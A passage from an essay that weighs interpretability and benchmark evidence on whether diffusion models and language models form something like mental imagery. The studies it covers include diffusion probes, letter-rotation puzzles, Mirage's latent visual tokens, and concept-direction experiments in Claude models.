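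Now suppose that, partway through generating a new picture, the same number is again 0.8 and the network again returns −0.35. The estimate of the clean value is again 1.8. The system does not stop there, because an estimate from such a noisy mixture usually gives a blurry picture. It mixes the two estimates at a lower noise level, say with α = 0.8 and σ = 0.6, which gives 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.6 × (−0.35) = 1.23. This becomes part of the input to the next step. (Some newer models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, predict a related quantity called velocity, but the idea is the same.)

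The network does the same calculation to remove noise in training and in generation, but only in training was there an original image, with a clean value of 2.

### Does generation reuse the weights of perception?

Langland-Hassan argues that generative networks may have mental imagery under Nanay's definition, which is perceptual processing without matching sensory input. He says their processing can reasonably be called perceptual because it reuses networks and weights first trained for perceptual discrimination, with a prompt in place of the sensory stimulus. Because this claim is about weights, we can check it against the architecture.

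A standard GAN does not reuse its detector when it produces a picture. The generator and detector have separate weights, and the detector influences the generator only during training, when what it has learned about goats, for example, shapes the generator's weights.

The claim fits a diffusion model much better. The model turns noise into a picture with the same weights that processed noisy versions of real images in training. Those weights were trained for restoration rather than discrimination, but it seems hard to restore a noisy photograph of a goat without registering, in some sense, where the goat is. Other researchers have used a diffusion model's activations to divide images into labelled regions. I think it is fair to call this processing perceptual.

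The input is pure noise at the first step, but by the middle of the process it is a half-finished picture of a burning building. The network is then responding to something that matches what it represents, which is closer to a person looking at her own sketch than to a person imagining. So on Nanay's definition, the early steps are the best candidates for imagery, provided that the activations already represent a scene.

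Some multimodal transformers convert images into tokens and use one set of weights both to process a user's photograph and to generate a picture. The claim about reuse is most directly true of these models. Others use different components for input and output images, so each model needs its own check. Even shared weights can process two kinds of input quite differently, just as one language model can process both French and computer code.

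### Finding the layout before the picture

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, looked for scene layout inside Stable Diffusion v1.4, which was trained on flat images without depth information. They generated 1,000 pictures in 15 steps each and kept 617 after removing unsuitable ones. Other networks marked the foreground object's pixels in each finished picture and estimated how far away each part of the scene appeared to be. Chen and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict both from the activations at every step, using 246 pictures for training and 371 for testing.

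They scored the foreground probe with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. At the last step, the best layers scored 0.85, compared with at most 0.30 for an untrained copy of the network. For depth, the typical error was 0.47, compared with 0.95 for the untrained copy.

The results for early steps matter more here. By step 5 the foreground score was 0.84 and the depth error 0.53, although the picture decoded then looks like noise to a person. In one example, the probe outlined the main object at step 2, when a specialised object-detection network found nothing in the decoded picture.

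These activations also have something like a pictorial format. The probe applies the same weights at every position in a grid of activations, which can be as coarse as 8 by 8. Its reading at each position therefore concerns the matching part of the scene, and neighbouring positions stand for neighbouring regions. The network appears to use this layout. Chen and colleagues took the outline of the foreground object in pictures 512 pixels wide and shifted it by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically. They then changed the activations during the first five steps until the probe read the shifted outline, keeping the prompt and starting noise the same. Over 1,855 trials, the object in the new picture matched the shifted outline with a median Dice score of 0.69. The unaltered picture would have scored 0.46, since the old and new outlines partly overlap. A similar change to the depth activations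 reduced the median mismatch from 1.02 to 0.63.

A depth map has only one distance for each point in the picture, so it can't represent a cat hidden behind a suitcase. Calling it a three-dimensional model of the room would go too far.

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) looked at the first of 50 steps in the same model. They used sparse auto-encoders to find features that go with particular objects, then predicted where each object named in the prompt would end up. The network's input at this step is pure noise, but the method still gave a rough guess: the predicted and actual regions had an overlap of about 0.26, measured as the shared area divided by the total area the two cover.

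They also tried to force a bee, a book or a dog into one quarter of the picture. Strong changes worked in the early stage but failed from the middle stage on. In one case, the intervention turned a teacup into a second book and left the large book where it was. When they tried to change the style, early changes altered the composition without producing the style, middle ones succeeded, and late ones affected only fine texture. So the network seems to fix the rough position of things before their detailed appearance.

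### How much do early readings show?

In many versions of the procedure, the only randomness is in the starting noise, so the noise and the prompt together determine the finished picture. A powerful enough probe could in principle calculate every detail from them before the network had done anything. Finding information about the picture early therefore shows little about the network unless the probe is simple or an intervention confirms the finding. Chen and colleagues' linear probes are simple, and they did badly on the untrained copy of the network.

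The problem is more serious for Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to answer questions about the final picture from activations inside Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28. Some questions concerned details the prompt left open. For the prompt "capital letter a", a question might ask what colour the letter is. At all three steps, the trained model answered more accurately than a vision-language model of similar size that saw the picture decoded at that step. It did badly without the activations, or with activations from a different picture, so it was not just guessing from the question.

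Their interventions provide better evidence that the reader had found something the generator uses. They used the reader to rank 1,375 components of the network by how much each contributed to an attribute, such as whether a door is red or blue. They then replaced the top components' outputs with those from a run that had the other value. Replacing four components changed the attribute in 56% of cases, and replacing 32 changed it in 86%. Replacing 32 random components changed it in 12.5%. The study covered only one model, and another AI system judged the pictures, with no human check on its judgments. *DreamReader* (2026), a toolkit for this kind of research, describes causal work on text-to-image models as fragmented and largely limited to isolated probing.

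### What the layout is for

If imagining a particular scene requires a label as well as an image, the network has to keep the encoded prompt connected to the developing picture. Wang and colleagues found how this can work by training small diffusion models on prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". In one version, a single attention head linked the words for the spatial relation to the part of the canvas where the first object should go. It was active at the first step, before there was any image. A second head, active later, passed on the object's shape. Blocking the first head's access to the relation words reduced the proportion of correct arrangements from 67% to 33%.

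The connection can be fragile. When Wang and colleagues used a standard pretrained text encoder, the network learned to take the relation and the object's description from a single token, and adding one filler word to the prompt made its accuracy collapse. Yamamoto and colleagues found that in Stable Diffusion 3.5, the text contributes less through attention as the picture takes shape. The encoded prompt may therefore include a cat hidden in a suitcase, but the network would presumably make little use of it once the suitcase is in place.

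A standard text-to-image model can use the early layout only to finish the picture, whereas a person who sees a well can say what is near it and walk around it. In Yamamoto and colleagues' experiments, the separately trained reader answered the questions, so the results don't show that the generator could use its own layout to answer anything. In this respect, the layout is more like the faint outline under a painting than like a percept. It also differs from the predicted scenes that some agents use to plan.

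Whether the early states of a diffusion model count as mental images depends on the definition. I think they probably qualify under Nanay's, because the network used the same kind of processing on real images and nothing in the input matches the scene. They also come close to Kosslyn's pictorial format. But they don't qualify if imagery must be available for the same range of uses as a percept, however good the generator is at finishing pictures.

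### Counting the columns of the Panthéon

Even the evidence for a layout is controversial if one rejects the idea that activations represent things. Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023) reject it in *Rejecting Cognitivism*, arguing that what engineers call a network's representations are representations for the engineers. They propose comparing networks with careful descriptions of lived experience instead. Their argument applies to probes, because only the researcher receives a probe's output. It is weaker against interventions, because changing the activations moved the object in the finished picture whether or not anyone was reading them.

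In *The Imaginary* (1940), Jean-Paul Sartre held that a mental image contains only what the person imagining puts into it, so inspecting it reveals nothing new. In an example he took from the philosopher Alain, people who say they can picture the Panthéon in Paris find that they cannot count its columns, as they could if they were standing in front of it.

By contrast, a generated picture of the Panthéon shows a definite number of columns, right or wrong, that anyone can count. The states that come before it are a better match. Yamamoto and colleagues' reader could answer questions about placement, lighting and viewpoint fairly early, but its accuracy on the number of objects rose sharply only between steps 13 and 21. So at some stage the network may represent a row of columns across the front of a building without representing how many there are, much as Dennett's tiger has an indefinite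 number of stripes.

The comparison is suggestive, but I would not rely on it much. Yamamoto and colleagues note that low accuracy may only mean that their reader missed information that was there, and the starting noise may already have fixed the number. A person can also picture the Panthéon without ever settling how many columns it has, whereas a diffusion model that runs to the end always fills them in. A user who types "capital letter a" and gets a dark green letter has discovered something she did not put into the image. But the green came from the network, so it is a surprise only if the user, not the network, is the one imagining.

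Sartre was also describing conscious experience, and he denied that a mental image is a small picture inside the mind. A grid of activations that doesn't specify the number of columns would share one feature with the experience he described, but this wouldn't be evidence that the network has any experience.

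## Do language models use imagery when they solve imagery tasks?

An image generator's early layout leads only to a picture, so it is hard to check whether the generator could use that layout for anything else. Researchers can give a language model a task that people seem to solve by picturing something and see whether it gets the right answer, but finding out how it got the answer is harder.

### A D, a J and an umbrella

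One imagery task is to picture a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left, attach a capital J to the middle of its bottom edge, and identify the result. The D starts with its straight side on the left and its curve on the right. The turn puts the straight side at the bottom and the curve at the top, forming a dome. The J hangs below as a handle with a hooked end, so the whole shape looks like an umbrella.

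Finke, Pinker and Farah published puzzles of this kind in 1989. Both sides of the debate between Kosslyn and Pylyshyn can explain how someone might solve them. Many psychologists have thought that people can do so only with pictorial imagery, because neither letter has anything to do with umbrellas and the answer isn't recognizable until the last step, so a person seems to have to put the shape together and then look at it. But anyone who knows what umbrellas are like can also get the answer from the description "a dome with a flat underside and a hooked stick beneath it".

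In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) gave language models puzzles like this. They took 12 from the original study, making the wording clearer, and wrote 48 new ones of two to four steps. One new puzzle starts with two lowercase o's side by side and touching, then adds a third o on top and a v underneath. "Ice cream", "balloons" and "flower bouquet" are all reasonable answers.

McCarty and Morales also tested 100 people online. Each person answered 15 of the 60 puzzles without drawing anything. The puzzles were played as audio recordings so that the look of a printed letter would not affect the letter people imagined. Another 376 people rated how well each answer fitted a picture of the finished shape, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). These raters gave high marks to very literal answers such as "bd", so McCarty and Morales also rated every answer themselves and averaged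 the two scores.

| | Mean score | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 | Higher (p < .0001) |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 | Higher (p = .0004) |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 | Higher (p < .0001) |
| o3 | 3.13 | Higher, but misses the corrected threshold (p = .0067) |
| People | 2.85 | |
| o3 with generated images | 2.77 | No significant difference |
| o4-mini | 2.66 | No significant difference |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 | No significant difference |
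| GPT-4.1 | 2.12 | Lower |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 | Lower |

McCarty and Morales count o3 among the models that outperformed people, but its result misses their own threshold for statistical significance. They made 18 comparisons with the human scores. At the usual threshold of .05, about one of the 18 would come out significant by chance even if there were no real differences. To correct for this, they divided .05 by 18, which gives a threshold of .0028. The p-value for o3 is .0067. The other three models at the top of the table meet the corrected threshold.

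Two features of the scoring also call for some caution. The statistical test compared individual answers rather than people, and each person gave 15 answers. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so the p-values may be somewhat too small. In addition, two researchers who knew the intended answers provided half of every score. Neither problem seems likely to explain all of Gemini 3 Pro's 0.8-point lead.

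Memorization does not easily explain the scores either. The 12 original puzzles may well have been in the training data, but the 48 new ones could not have been, and no model solved all of the originals. However, people gave some form of "I don't know" 54 times, while the models never did, even on puzzles that almost no one solved.

The best model in the table is a preview version from November 2025, and companies have released several generations of models since. The low scores further down are therefore weak evidence of what current models can do. The question of what a high score means will stay relevant for longer.

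### Three explanations for a right answer

McCarty and Morales consider three explanations. The first is that the model works purely with propositions, having learned everything it knows about the shape of a D from text. It would then solve the puzzle by something like inference: the straight side is on the left, a left turn moves the left side to the bottom, so the straight side is now at the bottom. The second is that the reasoning is still language-like, but training on images has given the model knowledge of shapes that is hard to get from text. The third is that the model forms something like a picture and manipulates it.

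They favour the propositional explanations, partly because of the results when they varied how much the models reasoned. OpenAI's reasoning models write text before they answer, and a setting controls how much they write. GPT-5 scored 2.04 with minimal reasoning, 2.53 with low, 2.97 with medium and 3.35 with high, although the difference between medium and high was not statistically significant. If writing more text leads to better answers, the models may be using language to solve the tasks.

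This is reasonable evidence that the written text helps, but it doesn't rule out that the network also uses pictures. Each extra word gives the network another pass through its layers, which it could use to build up a picture in stages. Kosslyn, after all, took longer scanning times as evidence for pictorial images.

Their other argument is that generated images did not help, although they might be expected to if the task requires pictures. They had o3 draw the shape at each step with an image generator and consult the drawings, and its score fell from 3.13 to 2.77 (p = .0087, against a threshold of .0167 for this set of comparisons). GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no significant change. However, image generators often make mistakes when they combine shapes, and a drawing with the J in the wrong place would mislead anyone who relied on it. The result therefore shows that these drawings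 were poor aids, but it is weak evidence about whether o3's activations were picture-like when it worked without them.

A model that receives and produces only text may still represent information in another format internally. The Othello network mentioned earlier received only lists of moves, yet its activations encoded the state of the board. A language model that reads about a D and a J could in principle encode the letters in a similar way, as strokes on a small grid.

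One way to separate the first explanation from the other two is to compare a model trained only on text with a similar one also trained on images. McCarty and Morales had one such pair. Qwen 3 scored 1.58 and its vision-language relative, Qwen 3 VL, scored 1.99, not a significant difference (p = .109). But both scores were so close to the minimum of 1 that the comparison could hardly have shown much. The companies behind the successful models don't disclose enough about their design for anyone to make the same comparison with those models.

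A model might also solve the umbrella puzzle with spatial representations alone, a possibility that overlaps with the other three. Some researchers distinguish object imagery, which represents what things look like, from spatial imagery, which represents where their parts are. Some people with brain damage have lost the first and kept the second. Solving the puzzle requires the positions of a few strokes, not colour or texture. Whether the spatial representations would count as pictorial depends on whether they are more like a map or a list of coordinates, and a model could reach the answer "umbrella" with either.

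### People who report no images

The same problem arises for people. Between 1 and 4 percent of people report having no conscious mental imagery, a condition psychologists call aphantasia. According to the studies that McCarty and Morales review, people with aphantasia do almost as well as everyone else on imagery tasks. They often say they used words to solve them.

In McCarty and Morales's sample of 100 people, one participant had the lowest possible score on a standard questionnaire about the vividness of visual imagery but came fifth on the letter puzzles. Seven people reported extremely vivid imagery. Three finished between 18th and 24th, and the other four between 77th and 94th. Across the whole sample, vividness did not predict success (r = −0.17, p = .094).

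One aphantasic participant is very little evidence, and researchers disagree about how people with aphantasia succeed at imagery tasks. They may reason in words, as many of them report. They may lack only object imagery and still have spatial imagery. Or they may have visual imagery that they don't experience, as Nanay and others have proposed.

McCarty and Morales write that if the pictorial view were right, aphantasic people should be unable to do these tasks. This doesn't follow, because the pictorial view is about the format of a representation, while aphantasia is defined by reports of experience. Aphantasia does show that we can't tell how a person solved the puzzle from either a right answer or a report of "no images." There is no reason to think we can tell more from a language model's right answer.

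### A model trained to produce mental images

Some engineers have tried to build imagery into a language model. In *Machine Mental Imagery*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe Mirage, a system they made by further training the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. A language model normally takes each word it produces as its next input. When Mirage produces a special marker, it instead takes its final activations as the next input. It does this a few times, usually four, and then goes back to writing words. Yang and colleagues call these activations latent visual tokens and compare them to the rough sketches that people form while thinking.

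The training is meant to make the tokens visual, since nothing described so far does. It starts from a puzzle and a helper image, which for a maze is the map with the correct route drawn on it in red arrows. A larger model writes reasoning that refers to the helper image at a particular point, and Mirage learns from the result in two stages.

In the first stage, the helper image goes through the model's own image-processing layers, which produce a list of activations for every patch of the image. Averaging reduces these to four target lists. When Mirage reaches the point where the image belongs, it has to produce activations that resemble the targets. Training minimizes

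L₁ = L_visual + γ L_text

where L_visual gets smaller as the tokens point more nearly in the same direction as the targets, L_text gets smaller as the model assigns higher probability to the right words, and γ is usually 0.1. In the second stage, Yang and colleagues drop L_visual. The model produces its own tokens, and training adjusts them only through their effect on the words that come afterwards. A final round of reinforcement learning rewards correct answers.

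The first stage fits Nanay's definition of imagery surprisingly well, because Mirage learns to produce roughly the activations that the helper image would have caused, without receiving that image. Its input still includes the empty maze, but not the route. It is more doubtful that the format is pictorial, because averaging an image down to four tokens, each a list of numbers, discards much of its layout. If each token stands for one part of the scene, the four tokens can represent only four parts of it.

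Mirage solved 58% of the maze-planning puzzles, compared with 47% for the same base model trained on the same reasoning without visual tokens. It solved 52% without the first stage of training and 21% without the second. But the written reasoning seems to have hurt performance. A model that Yang and colleagues trained to answer directly, without reasoning or visual tokens, solved 72%, and adding visual tokens raised this to 76%. On three other sets of spatial problems, Mirage beat the best text-only version by one to three percentage points.

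Yang and colleagues also plotted the tokens alongside the activations for ordinary words and images. The tokens clustered just outside the images and far from the words, which suggests that they kept something from their visual training but doesn't show that they carry the content of the helper image. Another result suggests that they carry only part of it. When a trained model received the actual helper image as input, it solved nearly 100% of the mazes. Mirage should have done about as well if its tokens contained everything in that image in a usable form.

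### Puzzles that are hard to put into words

A better test would use puzzles where pictures have a clear advantage. Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) designed five kinds of such puzzles for *MENTISOCULI*, each with five difficulty levels and 30 puzzles per level. The models had to fit pieces into an outline, fold a chain of hinged shapes, locate the holes in a sheet of paper that was folded and punched, restore a scrambled photograph by sliding its tiles, and free a red car from a crowded car park by moving the other cars. The cars stand at odd angles rather than on a grid, so a short description won't capture their positions.

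Zeller and colleagues compared models that reason only in text, including Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1, with models that generate pictures as they reason, models that use visual tokens, and video generators. No visual method reliably did better than text. At the hardest level, the text models and the picture-generating models were all at or below chance on every kind of puzzle. Five volunteers, two of whom co-wrote the study, solved more than 60% of the hardest car puzzles when given 30 seconds for each.

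Zeller and colleagues checked Mirage directly by training one version on the car puzzles with visual tokens and another with text only, using the same 1,000 examples for both.

| Level | With visual tokens | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| 3 | 50% | 43.3% |
| 4 | 26.7% | 40% |
| 5 | 10% | 16.7% |

With 30 puzzles per level, the model answered 85 of 150 correctly with the tokens and 88 without them, although the version with tokens had an extra stage of training. The differences at individual levels are only one to four puzzles and could easily be chance. This is one kind of puzzle, so the result doesn't overturn the gains Yang and colleagues reported on others, but those gains evidently don't carry over to every spatial task.

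Zeller and colleagues found that the picture-generating models failed partly because they drew badly and partly because they could not use the drawings well. Cars appeared and disappeared from one drawing to the next, and the mistakes accumulated. When Zeller and colleagues replaced the drawings with correct ones, the Gemini models did much better at fitting pieces into an outline. At hinge folding and paper folding, correct drawings only brought them up to the level of their text-only counterparts, and on other puzzles they still did not reliably beat chance. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL, which cannot draw, gained more from the correct drawings, so at least some models can reason from a good picture.

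Zeller and colleagues also rewrote the car puzzles as text that gave the coordinates, size and direction of every car, a version people would find exhausting. Solving it requires calculating which cars would collide. Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 did about as well on it as the human volunteers had done with the pictures. These models can therefore solve a difficult spatial problem given in words and numbers, though they often fail when given the same problem as an image. Because the letter puzzles, including the umbrella puzzle, are also given in words, this result makes the propositional explanation of McCarty and Morales's results more plausible, but it does not show that the models handled the D and the J in the same way.

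The effect of longer reasoning fits this pattern. GPT-5 did better on the letter puzzles the more it wrote. On the car puzzles in picture form, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 gained almost nothing from a higher reasoning setting, even though GPT-5.1 wrote 13 times as much on average.

### Removing the visual tokens

Success rates don't show whether Mirage uses its visual tokens when it solves a puzzle. In *Mental Imagery That Matters*, Luo, Dugad and colleagues (2026) tested this with causal interventions on Mirage and three similar systems, SkiLa, CoVT and Monet.

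For each system, they recorded its reasoning on 100 problems and the probability it gave to its final answer. They then changed the recorded reasoning and measured the probability again. In some runs they removed the visual tokens, swapped them for tokens from another problem, or shuffled their order. In others they did the same to the written reasoning and left the visual tokens alone. If a system gives its answer a probability of 0.80 with its visual tokens and 0.79 without them, the tokens contributed very little to that probability.

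In most cases, changing the visual tokens made little difference and changing the text made considerably more. Luo and colleagues were careful not to remove sentences like "Therefore, the answer is B", which would have made the text look important for a trivial reason. (Monet was an exception, because its reasoning has only one visual block and no text between blocks.)

Their detailed figures for Mirage are less clear-cut than this summary. They plotted the logarithm of each answer's probability after the change against its logarithm before, and fitted a straight line. A slope close to 1 means that the answers kept roughly the same relative probabilities. For the visual tokens, the slopes were 0.87 for removal, 0.94 for swapping and 0.93 for shuffling. For the text, they were 0.59, 0.92 and 0.68. The figures for removal and shuffling come from only 39 problems, and the two slopes for swapping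 are nearly the same. An equal drop in the logarithm for every answer would also leave the slope unchanged. The average drops are better evidence, and in most conditions they were larger for the text.

This test could also miss some effects of the tokens. If the tokens determined which way Mirage turned in the maze, and Mirage then wrote "turn left", removing them afterwards would make no difference, because the text would already contain what they contributed. To address this, Luo and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they altered the first block of visual tokens and had the model rewrite everything after it. For a model trained in the same way as Mirage, only 15–17% of the answers changed, and accuracy did not fall from its original 52%. This result is more convincing because the tokens could influence everything the model wrote after them.

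Luo and colleagues attribute this to the training. The first stage rewards the model for producing tokens that resemble the helper image, and the second rewards it for writing the right words. Neither stage requires the words to depend on the tokens. These systems can still do better than the models they were built from. Luo and colleagues suggest that the tokens may give the network extra steps of computation, break its reasoning into stages, or change how it attends to the original image. In any of these cases, the content of the tokens would be irrelevant, like the picture on the screen under the bonnet of Dennett's car.

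Training can make a model rely more on its visual tokens, however. Luo and colleagues trained a new version with a penalty for making the same predictions with and without access to its visual tokens. Altering the tokens then changed 29–37% of its answers and lowered its accuracy by up to 9 points. The average score across nine sets of visual problems rose from 59.7% to 62.4%.

This version comes closer to using its tokens as a person might use an image, but the penalty requires only that the tokens have some effect. Tokens that encode "turn left" could meet that requirement without depicting a route. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not require the tokens to correspond to parts of an image. Showing that the model uses them as images would take a test like the one suggested earlier for the well on Kosslyn's island, but with one part of the imagined route altered instead.

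### Asking models how vivid their images are

Psychologists usually measure how vivid a person's imagery is by asking the person to rate it. Ranjan and Odegaard (2025), in the preprint *Psychological Imagination Networks Show Cross-Population Centrality and Clustering Alignment in Humans*, gave language models two of the questionnaires used with people. One has 32 items about scenes such as a rising sun or a railway station, each rated from 1 to 5. The other has 21 items covering seven kinds of experience, including sounds and smells. The human ratings came from 2,743 people in Florida, Poland and London, and the model ratings came from four versions of Gemma 3 and two of Llama.

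To simulate a population, Ranjan and Odegaard ran each model 1,000 times, with 200 invented personalities and five instructions about imagery. Models' totals on the first questionnaire averaged 43.2 when the prompt said they had aphantasia and 141.3 when it said they had extremely vivid imagery. The average was 114.6 with no instruction about imagery, higher than the 107.8 when the prompt said their imagery was typical.

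The networks in the title are diagrams of which ratings go together. A person who rates one detail of the railway station as vivid tends to rate the others as vivid too, and some items are more strongly connected to the rest than others. Ranjan and Odegaard measured how strongly each item was connected and compared the results across groups. For the first questionnaire, the Florida and Poland groups correlated at about 0.60, while a model and a human group typically correlated at 0.13. For the second, the Florida and London groups correlated at 0.43, while a model and a human group typically correlated at 0.09. When each model rated the items of the first questionnaire separately, the ratings from five of the six models formed one large cluster per model, while human ratings formed four to six clusters.

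Ranjan and Odegaard suggest that human ratings reflect memories organized by experience, which models trained on text lack. But the instructions about imagery offer a simpler explanation for the single cluster. They caused much of the variation between the simulated respondents, and an instruction like "you have aphantasia" lowers every rating at once. The models tested were also fairly small, and none was a frontier model.

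Whatever the explanation, we can learn almost nothing from the scores about whether the models have imagery. Changing a sentence in the prompt moved the average by nearly 100 points on a scale that spans 128. A model that has learned how people with aphantasia describe themselves can fill in the questionnaire as they would, whatever its activations are like. A low score would also be weak evidence against imagery, since people with aphantasia may have imagery they are not aware of. The ratings would be more informative if they changed when researchers altered the model's activations without changing the prompt, because the prompt's wording could not explain the change.

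## Can a network call something to mind on request and tell it from what it sees?

If someone asks you to picture an orange while you copy out a sentence, you can usually do it, and you won't reach for the orange. People can usually control what they imagine and tell it apart from what they perceive. There are exceptions to both. A tune can get stuck in your head against your will, and in 1910 the psychologist Cheves Perky secretly projected faint pictures onto a screen while people tried to imagine the same objects there, and they took the pictures for their own mental images.

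Voluntary control also separates imagining from belief. People can picture an elephant in the kitchen, or suppose that there is one, but they can't simply decide to believe it. Both imagistic and attitudinal imagining can be voluntary in this way, so if a network can call something to mind on request, we would need other evidence to tell which kind it resembles.

### Thinking about aquariums while writing something else

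Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In a second version of the prompt, Lindsey told them not to think about the word. The sentence was the same in both versions, so a difference in the activations could not come from what the model was writing.

To get a concept direction for each word, Lindsey recorded the activations just before a model answered "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracted the average for other words. The measure of how strongly the model represented the word was the cosine similarity between its activations h and the concept direction c:

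cos(h, c) = h·c / (‖h‖ ‖c‖)

This score is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, regardless of their magnitudes. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. Lindsey used the scores for unrelated words as a baseline.

When Claude Opus 4.1 was told to think about aquariums, its activations about two thirds of the way through the model matched the direction for aquariums well on some words of the sentence. They matched only slightly when it was told not to think about them. Across random choices of word and sentence, every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, and the difference was typically larger in the older and less capable models. Most models still represented the word above the baseline when told not to think about it.

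In Opus 4.1 the extra activity had disappeared by the last layer, so it had effectively no influence on the next word. In the Claude 3 models it was still there, and Lindsey compares this to an impulse to say the word. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums had nearly the same effect as the instruction.

Lindsey's modest explanation is that some attention heads probably pick up information from earlier words fairly indiscriminately, which would carry a trace of "aquariums" into whatever the model writes next. The instruction may mark the word as worth attending to and so strengthen the trace. Models probably learned to do this to talk about a topic on request, and silent thinking may use the same mechanism. This would still be a form of control, since people presumably also keep things in mind by attending to them, but the model would be attending to a word it had just read.

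### Words that a model is ready to say

Lindsey had to choose a word in advance and look for its direction. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a "Jacobian lens", which can find words nobody thought to look for. It lists the words that a model's activations at a given layer tend to make it say, either immediately or later.

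A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Suppose that raising one activation in a middle layer by 0.01 raises one activation in the last layer by 0.03 in one passage and by 0.01 in another. The rates are 3 and 1, and their average is 2. Gurnee and colleagues computed averages like this for every pair of activations, using a thousand passages:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of activations at layer ℓ for token t, and h_final,t′ is the list at the last layer for the same token or a later one. To read a list of activations h from layer ℓ, they multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's own final step:

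lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

The function norm rescales the list, W_U is the fixed table of weights that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The tokens with the highest numbers are the readout. Averaging over passages is important because activations that represent a spider make a model say "eight" if a passage asks about legs, but not in most other passages. On average across many passages, they make "spider" more likely.

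Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through the word "crookedly", the top word in the lens readout was "orange" across a range of layers. Other layers gave "fruit", "thinking", "imagine" and "imagery". The last two don't establish that the model was imagining, because the lens lists words that the model is ready to output, and a model told to concentrate on fruit might well be ready to output "imagery" without having any mental imagery.

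When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the readout went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" in successively later layers. The model could also hold two concepts at once, but it had trouble doing multi-step arithmetic while holding another concept.

To test whether the model uses what the lens reads, Gurnee and colleagues replaced one word's direction with another's and left the rest of the activations unchanged. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. It named soccer, but when they replaced "soccer" with "rugby" in its activations, it named rugby. In another, the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The readout in the middle layers included "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this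 type, the swap produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

A single swap can affect several kinds of answer. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, language and continent the model gave for the country. Swaps like this were less reliable overall, succeeding in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They also left some processing unchanged. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" as the model processed a Spanish passage, it identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

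The contents that Gurnee and colleagues found are much closer to something a system can call up and put to different uses than an image generator's early layout or Mirage's visual tokens are. However, the evidence that the model can call up a content and the evidence that it uses one come mostly from different experiments. In the copying experiments, the model held a content on request, but the researchers only read the activations. Swapping contents changed the model's answers, but mostly on questions that did not ask it to hold anything in mind. The sport experiment most clearly combines the two kinds of evidence.

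### What the comparison with the brain leaves out

Gurnee and colleagues interpret these results using global workspace theory. On this theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialized systems at once. Gurnee and colleagues claim only that some functions are similar in language models and the brain, and take no position on whether the models have experiences.

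The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped to develop a version of the theory that requires more than wide availability. In their version, distant areas of the brain excite one another in loops, which suddenly amplify a piece of information and keep it active. A transformer has no such loops within a single pass through its layers. Gurnee and colleagues accept this difference, but suggest that a long series of layers might have some of the same effects. They did find something like the sudden amplification. When they gave a model an artificial blend of two country names, the early layers represented the blend roughly in proportion, but from a little over a third of the way through, the activations settled on one country or the other.

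The lack of loops matters for imagining even if we set consciousness aside. A person who keeps an orange in mind for ten seconds has to sustain the thought, and it fades if she is distracted. A language model can use the prompt again for every token it generates and reactivate "citrus fruits" each time. A thought that seems to last a whole sentence may be more like a series of brief reactivations.

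### Is it more than an echo of the prompt?

In most of these experiments, the prompt contains the word that the researchers then look for in the activations, so the activations might show only what psychologists call priming. In people, reading a word makes them quicker to recognize it and related words for a while, and nobody would say that this requires imagining anything.

The word's presence can't be the whole explanation, because "Think about aquariums" and "don't think about aquariums" both contain it but have different effects. Lindsey also tried sentences that mention the word without instructing the model, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". The difference between the positive and negative versions was much smaller or disappeared, so the model does not just respond to a "not" near the word.

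These controls show that the contrast between positive and negative depends on an instruction or incentive, but they don't show that a mention produces a weaker representation than an instruction does. Gurnee and colleagues report that a bare mention can sometimes prime a concept almost as strongly as an explicit instruction to focus on it. In one of their experiments, with 40 concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge, the concept appeared among the top five words in the readout in nearly every trial, whether the instruction was to think about it or not to think about it. Other phrasings suppressed the concept more. "Ignore", for example, reduced its presence well below the level for "think about", though not to the level of a prompt that didn't mention it.

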